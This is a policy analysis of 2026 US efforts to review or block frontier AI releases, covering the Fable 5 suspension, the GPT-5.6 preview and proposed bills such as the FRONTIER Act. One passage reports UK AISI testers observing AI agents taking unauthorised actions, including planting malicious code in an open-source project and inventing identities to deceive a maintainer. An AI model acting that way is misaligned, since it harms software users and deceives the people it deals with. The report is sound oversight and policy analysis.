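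Lawyers and AI safety groups pointed out other weaknesses. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that a developer has little chance of contesting the NSA's decision about its model, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard. The Center for AI Safety observed that the order divided testing among several security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role. The order never names CAISI and gives its parent agency only a consulting role. The NSA presumably knows more about how states attack computers, but CAISI had done more than 40 model evaluations, and an effective review would need both kinds of knowledge.

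### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after the order and almost eight weeks before the new scheme was due. On the same day it gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners.

US officials had already helped test Fable 5 before its launch, but what they found, and whether anyone with authority considered it, is not public. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that in the weeks before launch it had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations to attack the safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. It did not say how many of those hours involved the US government. When Anthropic announced the launch, it reported UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak but no result from any US agency. Axios'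 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned date and that officials had not objected.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. After a dispute over military uses of its models, the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The two also quarrelled over access to Mythos Preview, the earlier restricted model. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations to receive it, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the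 NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned to White House officials, during a call about another subject, that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak of Fable. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, but also said that the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models were a concern. Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

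Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source on Anthropic's side said the first warning was a call at 1 pm, which gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. In both accounts, Anthropic did not initially withdraw the models. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 pm both models were offline.

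The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the requirement also covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick the letter would in effect force the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

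The government did not publish the letter, but according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the letter cited concerns over "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never written one this broad. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He doubted that the powers it relied on covered a public service whose users only exchange messages with a model on the company's servers.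 The letter also raised a constitutional question, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday to negotiate, and at least half a dozen government offices took part in the technical discussions. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was publicly available again the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because its users were known American organisations.

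### Was the jailbreak serious enough?

Administration officials maintained that the jailbreak opened up dangerous hacking abilities. One told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were below Mythos's level. The official added that any model at or above that level would need to go through the administration so that the national security agencies could prepare their defences. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, blamed Anthropic's attitude and said the suspension would not have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem.

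Anthropic mainly replied that older and rival models could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. It also found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws as Fable. People outside the company largely agreed. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to its contents. In an open letter covered in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), security leaders made the same point about rival models, including the Chinese model Kimi, which American export controls could not keep from foreign attackers.

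The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic was assessing the marginal risk of what the jailbreak had produced, which was close to nothing if weaker public models could produce it too. Officials were worried about the abilities behind Fable's safeguards. A gap in a Mythos-class model's safeguards is more alarming than the same gap in a weaker model's, because a skilled attacker might widen it and reach abilities that no other public model has.

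That worry was reasonable, but someone had to test whether the gap could be widened. Anthropic said that the reported technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so. A US official said that the government had run its own tests, but described no results. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about the jailbreak itself. The government's case depends on tests that outsiders cannot examine and on a mistrust of the company that had been growing for months.

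CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The US official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic arrived in Washington wanting to prove that it had already solved the problem, and that CAISI and the NSA told it that its changes were not good enough. Both accounts may be accurate, since a system can be very strong overall and still have one weakness that needs further work. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its technical opinion gives little support to the decision to suspend Fable for every user. If the first repairs were inadequate, as the official's account suggests, the review improved the product. Both accounts are second-hand, and only CAISI's own findings could show how much each one leaves out.

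Users lost access for almost three weeks before the eventual fix, a stricter classifier that also raised more false alarms. How much they gained from it is less clear because, according to Anthropic, the technique had only ever unlocked routine defensive work.

The longer-lasting result may be the promises Anthropic made when the models returned. For any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give the government earlier access to both the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the testers. It will also notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and give them computing power for tests and research. Under this arrangement, Amazon's finding might have reached CAISI's specialists at the same time as it reached the Treasury secretary. But the arrangement does not settle who decides how to respond to such a finding, or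 by what standard.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

While Fable was still offline, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model family, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners before any wider release, Axios reported on 25 June. OpenAI announced the models the next day and gave about 20 customers access, although it had rated even Sol below Critical for hacking.

The government's role was a little unclear. Axios described the partners as government-approved, whereas OpenAI wrote that their participation "has been shared with the government". OpenAI's wording might mean only that officials had seen the list of partners, not that they could remove anyone from it.

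The request also went further than the executive order. The order offers developers a way to let the government see a model before other partners do, and to choose those partners with the government. It has no provision for delaying public release once partners have the model. For GPT-5.6, the government in effect added a 13-day wait between partner access and public release.

OpenAI complied, but said in the same announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability within weeks, while the company and the administration worked out a repeatable process for later models. A source told Axios that OpenAI was in daily technical discussions with officials about its release and did not know what they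 were discussing with Anthropic. Each company was therefore negotiating without knowing what the government had accepted from the other.

GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July. In its June announcement, OpenAI said that testing would continue during the preview, but it named no test that the models had to pass before the wider launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 13-day delay changed anyone's assessment of the risk. The delay was less disruptive than the loss of Fable because it began before the public had come to depend on the models. If officials are going to ask for restrictions, it is better that they ask before launch.

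OpenAI's objection is strongest on defence. Companies outside the chosen 20 could not use Sol to repair their software during the two-week preview, although attackers could not use it either. Neither effect can have been large in so short a time. If each new model were held back for months, the choice of partners would matter much more, and excluded companies would have good reason to ask how officials had made it.

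### A framework that the public cannot read

Agencies had until 1 August to turn the executive order into a working scheme. On 4 August, officials went through a draft in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, and only the companies that might take part would know the details (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). An official said the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), and it was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

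Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and argued that the country could not regulate its most important technology through secret, voluntary rules. The secrecy was harder to defend because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently confirmed that their models had broken into outside organisations.

Some secrecy is justified, because the test questions have to stay hidden from developers and a detailed description of what the NSA considers dangerous might help an attacker. Neither reason applies to the review procedure. The government could publish how long a review lasts, which official decides, what a developer may do while it waits and how it can challenge a finding. This would let the public see whether similar models get similar treatment, which was the subject of the main complaint about the suspension of Fable.

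### Who tests first, and which autumn models went through review

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that a British official confirmed this the next day. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations without first giving it to UK AISI, which had tested its predecessor.

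That reason fits the executive order, which treats early access as a head start for American defenders. But the request was counterproductive as a way to find faults in a model, because UK AISI is probably the two companies' most productive outside tester. Its staff repeatedly broke Sol's safeguards, and during hacking tests in the summer they recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes one case in which an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to win over a maintainer. The institute had switched off the safeguards and allowed internet access, so the episode did not represent commercial use, but Anthropic tightened its containment and monitoring afterwards.

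A tester that has to wait until after the launch can still find such problems, but by then people are using the model and it is too late for the developer to change its safeguards before release. If American testing takes up all the time before a launch, a rule that the US goes first in effect prevents the British institute from testing the model before release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again share unreleased models with UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The policy had lasted less than three weeks after it became public. Developers were still not required to cooperate with the institute.

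The dispute also produced some of the best evidence about which models the US government reviewed in the autumn. A senior official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is accurate, the policy covered OpenAI's Astra as well as Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also said it was coordinating with the government to widen access to Mythos 5.1, which suggests officials had some influence over who received it.

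None of this establishes that a particular autumn model went through the August framework. A developer could have shown the government a model under its older CAISI agreement, or in informal talks like those that preceded GPT-5.6. Google made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before announcing it on 21 July, when the framework did not yet exist. Confirming that a model went through the framework would require knowing that its developer asked for a determination, that the NSA applied its threshold, and how long the government then had the model. The official's remark covers none of these. A public register with a date for each step would be enough to confirm it, without disclosing any test results.

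### How voluntary the reviews were

Before 12 June, a developer could plausibly believe it was free to decline a federal request about a release. Anthropic declined one that day by keeping Fable online past the 90-minute deadline, and the Commerce Department's letter arrived less than three hours after the deadline. "This is a de-facto licensing regime," one person told Axios, who expected companies to avoid crossing the White House from then on. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a process it openly disliked. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence of what it would have chosen without Anthropic's example.

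Formally, the American system gives the government only access to models, but in June it worked like an approval requirement without the usual rules. Anthropic's letter contained no specific account of the danger. The company didn't know what standard its repairs had to meet, and it got its models back as agency heads accepted the changes one by one. The European Commission's emergency power at least requires that a published law appears to have been breached.

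An informal system can be too lenient as easily as too harsh. A company on good terms with the administration might receive a quick and shallow review, or decline one, and the public would have no way to know. There is no evidence that this happened in 2026. But it is hard to rule out that political relations affected how strictly officials treated each developer, because the framework is secret and Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the government when it became the first company to lose a model.

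The testing went better than the decisions about release. Companies gave government specialists unreleased models, often with the safeguards removed, and fixed at least some of the problems the specialists found. They had their own reasons to do so, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants criminals to find a jailbreak first. Voluntary cooperation works for finding and fixing such flaws, but it is much less useful when the results suggest a delay the developer does not want, because then either the company gets its way or officials look for some other power to use against it.

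Anthropic concluded that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Bills in Congress would replace the present arrangements with such a process. Meanwhile, the administration has added to the voluntary system. In October its new AI task force adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

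On 3 December the heads of the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is for the developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. A court could not enforce that deadline, but the government could respond to a missed deadline in other ways, as it did with Anthropic in June.

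## Should a government be able to block a release?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline with an export-control power that Congress had written for other purposes. Four proposals circulated in Washington later that year, and none had become law by early December. Three would create an express power to stop a dangerous model. The fourth would set binding safety standards but leaves open how to enforce them. The proposals differ on who tests the model, who decides and how a developer can appeal. The most important design choice is who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive.

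### The burden of proof

When tests can't settle whether a model's risk is within the legal limit, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe, and tests of a new model put the chance somewhere between 0.1% and 5%. If the developer must prove that the risk is within the limit, the authority refuses the release, because the risk could be as high as 5%. The release goes ahead if the government must instead prove that the risk is above the limit, because it could be as low as 0.1%.

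The burden of proof matters here only because the range includes the limit. If further testing narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 0.8%, the developer could release the model under either rule, and if it narrowed to between 2% and 5%, the government could stop the release under either. But the burden also affects whether anyone does that testing. A developer that has to prove safety loses money until the question is settled, so it has a reason to pay for better tests. If the government has to prove danger, the developer benefits from the uncertainty, and it also controls the model and the logs and employs the staff who know most about them.

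The law also has to set how much proof is enough. Suppose experts who have seen all the evidence think there is a 70% chance that the model is under the limit and a 30% chance that it is over. If the standard is "more likely than not", the developer can prove safety and the government cannot prove danger, so the release goes ahead no matter who has the burden of proof. If the standard is 90% certainty, neither side can meet it, so whoever has the burden loses. If the government has the burden but needs only a reasonable suspicion, 30% may be enough to block the model, so a law can be strict even when it puts the burden on the government.

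### From SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a very large model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that they were wrong. Anthropic at first opposed even this. In a letter quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, the company asked for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the state should punish companies that caused catastrophes instead of telling companies how to prevent them. After the legislature softened the bill, Anthropic said that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed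 only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

The main federal bill came two years later. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated it for months. LawAI reports that Trahan decided to support it because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

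The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let developers release models without prior approval. They would have to publish a report on each new frontier model, much as California already requires. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, would also have to hire an outside verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. Before granting a licence, the department would have to find that the verifier is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate.

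The verifier judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill uses California's thresholds for catastrophic risk and requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". The definition leaves out information that people could easily get elsewhere, unless the other source is itself an AI foundation model. A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one, which prevents several companies from each claiming to add "no extra risk" to the others.

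The verifier must report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturns its earlier findings. No report is tied to a launch, so a developer could release a model between reports. After a bad report, the developer must tell the verifier how it will respond, and the verifier must give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. But the bill penalizes a developer only for failing to hire the verifier, give it access or file the documents, not for refusing to make the recommended changes. Later regulations might add that penalty.

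The power to block is a separate part of the bill, and it applies to every developer of a frontier model, whatever its size. The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model, including its development or internal use, if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has four stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The secretary can act on a preliminary judgement. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the secretary finds that the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days.
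2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. **Final order.** The secretary must publish a final order and give the facts and reasons for it. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.
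4. **Court.** The developer can then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

Although the secretary has the burden of proof, the power is stronger than it looks for two reasons. First, "adequate evidence" is probably a low standard. The bill does not define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it for information that supports a reasonable belief. Second, the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be a year away. A court might read the words more narrowly. On the literal reading, a secretary could probably block the model in the example above if a risk of between 0.1% and 5% counts as "material", but the bill does not set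 a threshold.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per day for each violation, and wilful violations could carry up to ten years in prison. The prison term is probably the stronger deterrent, because a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day.

If this law had been in force in June, the letter to Anthropic would have had to include a reasonably particular description of the danger and the conditions for ending the suspension. The law would also have made this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to avoid this process by citing a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology, which is close to the reason given in the June letter.

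### The Senate draft, Cantwell's framework and Anthropic's bill

Senate majority leader John Thune negotiated a separate bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

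The commerce secretary could also demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan. This puts more of the burden on the developer than the FRONTIER Act does. But the proof concerns the company's conduct rather than the model's safety, and a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still build a model that is unsafe to release.

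Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the tests. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on AI legislation planned for before the August recess. Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

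Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework on 7 October. NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, including open-source ones. Government and outside testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers complied. One of her committee aides suggested that officials with national-security expertise might test for weapons risks, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) notes that the framework contains no legislative text. Enforcement is also undecided, so a model that failed the tests might face a ban, a fine or neither.

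Anthropic's draft bill makes a block hardest to obtain. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* covered the policy framework the company published in June, which favoured giving governments this power. The draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would let the government use it only when the danger is foreseeable and imminent and meets the same California thresholds. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the danger must also come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

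Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This omission is a serious flaw that adding one sentence could fix.

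Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended requiring officials to go to court to halt a model. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that this power is substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse, and that officials also go to court over urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that ordinary workplace dangers do not threaten permanent, worldwide harm, and that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

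Federal courts can issue temporary orders within hours, so making the government go to court first need not cause much delay for a model that stays on the developer's servers. For open weights, even that short delay could make the process useless, because the developer might publish the weights before the judge rules. A law that requires a court order to block a release should therefore at least make the developer keep the weights private until the court decides.

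Hashim considers Anthropic's draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But the draft would let outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, without needing a licence. The developers they assess could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The payment rule would not prevent this, because a developer could still choose an evaluator known to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act reduces the problem by letting the government revoke a verifier's licence.

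| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | What must be shown | Appeal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, with licensed outside verifiers for the largest | The commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, supported by adequate evidence | Agency hearing, then federal court | Introduced in July; not law |
| Senate draft | Disputed; government auditors could test products | The government, with details undecided | That the model is unsafe; the developer must show reasonable care on request | Federal court | Not law; no text published by mid-September |
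| Cantwell's framework | Government and outside testers | Undecided | Failure to meet federal standards | Undecided | Principles only |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk from one of three causes | A court rules before any block | Not introduced; Anthropic promised revisions |

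All of these proposals except Cantwell's framework would also override some state laws. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act itself, introduced in July, sets no end date for the override. It would stop states from imposing their own disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting rules on frontier developers, but would leave alone their laws on child safety and on how people use AI. Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Cimino said the company would revise the section on state laws.

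Overriding state laws could be a fair exchange for a strong federal law, but a weak federal law might leave the country with less protection than it has now. Consumer Reports, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and other groups wrote to the Senate on 16 September, asking it to set a national minimum and let states add to it (letter published by ARI, 2026).

In autumn 2026, all of these proposals were unlikely to become law. As of 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). President Trump said that month that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would veto any new law. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

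### The case for requiring approval

None of the four proposals would require approval for every frontier model, though some well-known figures have supported licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, and Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing body that September.

The best argument for letting a government block a release is that a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no say in the release. Suppose, with invented figures, that launching a month early earns a company $2 billion and adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost the public $500 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, which is more than the gain. But if the company is worth $100 billion, it can lose no more than that in court, so its expected loss is only $1 billion and launching early is still profitable. This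 is the main weakness of relying on deterrence, which Anthropic's 2024 letter proposed. Compulsory insurance would help, though probably no insurer could cover $500 billion.

Competition discourages caution, because a company that delays a model may lose customers to a careless rival. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allow for weaker precautions when rivals take weaker ones. A common approval rule would remove that excuse among the companies it covers, but they would still face pressure from companies abroad.

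Some releases also cannot be undone. An authority can later approve a model it wrongly refused, but no order can recall weights once they are published. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions of a model, but the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly help them. It would not bind someone acting independently who had already downloaded a copy.

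These arguments are persuasive for open weights and for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, because neither released weights nor a pathogen can be recalled. They are weaker for a hosted model whose misuse would probably do little harm and be detected quickly. It would therefore make sense for the burden of proof to depend on whether the harm can be reversed. The developer would have to prove that a release with irreversible dangers was safe, while the government would have to prove that a release it could quickly withdraw was dangerous. This rule would still require reliable ways to measure risk, which other industries with approval systems took decades to develop.

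### How far drugs and aircraft are a guide

American drug law has at different times allowed new drugs to be sold by default and blocked them by default. From 1938, a manufacturer had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a drug was safe, but could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. Since 1962, the manufacturer has had to prove that the drug is both safe and effective and wait for approval, so a drug with unclear evidence stays off the market if the agency does not act.

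The FDA can put this burden on companies because each application is fairly narrow. It concerns a particular drug, at a stated dose, for patients with a particular condition, and a controlled trial can compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. A general-purpose model has no fixed use. The same model may write a school timetable and look for flaws in a bank's software. Some users will also try to get around its safeguards to cause harm, which drug trials generally don't have to account for. The nearest equivalent to a drug trial, Hong and colleagues' laboratory experiment with novices, was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

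The difference is not absolute, because American doctors can prescribe an approved drug for conditions it wasn't approved for. The US allows this partly because it also licenses doctors, much as a developer might give a riskier model only to vetted users. In one respect, the case for requiring approval is stronger for AI than for drugs, because a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, while a model that helps someone spread a disease harms people who never used it.

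Aircraft certification deals more directly with rare disasters. Regulators require that a failure that would cause a crash be "extremely improbable", which for large aircraft means a chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived that figure from experience:

- Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours.
- About a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours.
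- The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the risk equally among them:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

An AI regulator could not repeat this calculation today, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the first number, and no agreed list of the ways a model could cause one. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks by testing many valves, but they cannot use the same method to estimate how often a criminal will invent a new jailbreak. Aircraft designs also change slowly, and manufacturers need approval for major changes, whereas AI developers may replace a model within weeks.

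Requiring a regulator's approval does not guarantee independent scrutiny, because the regulator may lack the experts to provide it. The US aviation regulator lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work because it has too few specialists to do it all. It did this with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flawed flight-control system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

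The comparison works better for narrower decisions. A service that scans a customer's own code for flaws, for example, has a fairly fixed use, and testers can check whether customers can make it do anything else. A regulator could also approve a model for a particular group of vetted users and judge wider access separately. Certifying that a general-purpose model is safe for everyone and every purpose would be much harder.

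### The objections to licensing

Licensing has serious critics among researchers who accept that AI needs rules. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues argued that proposals for licensing, compulsory disclosure, registration and auditing often fail to address the harm that motivated them, or advance one public aim at the expense of another. They also doubted that the necessary technical methods and government institutions existed.

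The lack of agreed tests is the hardest objection to answer. A regulator with no accepted way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one may refuse everything, approve everything or decide by instinct. Supporters can reply that standards tend to develop once a law creates a need for them. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers could propose their own methods and would lose their licences if those methods became obsolete. Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a law that overrides state rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

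This reply justifies compulsory testing now, because regulators and evaluators learn by doing it, but it does not yet justify blocking every model whose developer fails to prove it safe. Where a danger has no credible test, requiring the developer to prove safety amounts to a ban, and a legislature that wants a ban should say so.

Licensing can also protect large companies from competition. In 2023 the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng accused big technology firms of exaggerating the danger of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Even without such motives, compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $20 million assessment would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million.

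Legislators can answer this with size thresholds. Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, defended the bill by saying that not every developer needs the same rules. Only a handful of companies would have to hire a verifier, so smaller rivals could even gain a cost advantage. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, especially as training becomes cheaper. The bill's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations makes this problem worse because officials may raise it but not lower it. Even the emergency power would not cover a model trained with less compute, however dangerous it was.

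Anthropic's experience in June strengthens the fear of political favouritism. Hashim described the company's draft as an attempt to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Mowshowitz takes the risk of abuse seriously but concludes that a formal power that companies can quickly challenge in court would be much better than the improvised one the government has already used.

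Mowshowitz is right about the principle, but the FRONTIER Act does not provide the quick challenge. A court could review a provisional order only after the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days and let the order lapse without a judge ever considering whether the evidence justified it. Fable's whole suspension lasted less than half that time. The secretary could also choose the officer who hears the developer's case, and overrule the department's under secretary for AI security. The bill does require the secretary to notify Congress within three days, and it prevents a second provisional order on the same facts. Letting a court review a provisional order within a week or so, while the model stayed offline, would be a better safeguard and would not make an urgent danger harder to stop.

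Other critics worry about research and free expression. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would damage academic research and open-source development. American courts are also suspicious of any rule that makes people get official permission before they publish. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a 1990s dispute over encryption software, a federal appeals panel held that export licensing for source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, although the court later withdrew that decision so the case could be reheard.

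It is unclear whether a model's weights would receive the same protection. Unlike source code, which people write partly for others to read, weights are billions of learned numbers from which nobody can read an idea. Most academics cannot afford to train a model large enough for the rules to cover, and under the FRONTIER Act, sharing a model mainly for evaluation or further development would not count as deployment. But researchers also study and adapt the open models that large companies publish, and they could not do this with a model whose publication the government had blocked. A rule limited to weights that testing had shown to pose severe dangers would be easier to defend in court than one that covered all large models.

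The remaining objection is that governments lack the expertise to decide well. To supply it, the FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private verifiers and Cantwell's framework on a mix of government and outside testers, while the Senate negotiators considered government auditors. Outside help is necessary, but Mowshowitz points out that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator misses a problem, officials may never know that they needed to decide whether to block the release.

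Congress could reduce this dependence by giving CAISI, which already tests unreleased models, the money and legal authority to repeat a sample of the verifiers' tests. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Commerce Department demand an extra assessment from a verifier to check earlier findings, but the developer or its verifier would still supply the evidence. Government testers who ran some of the tests themselves would be more likely to notice when a developer had chosen a lenient evaluator.

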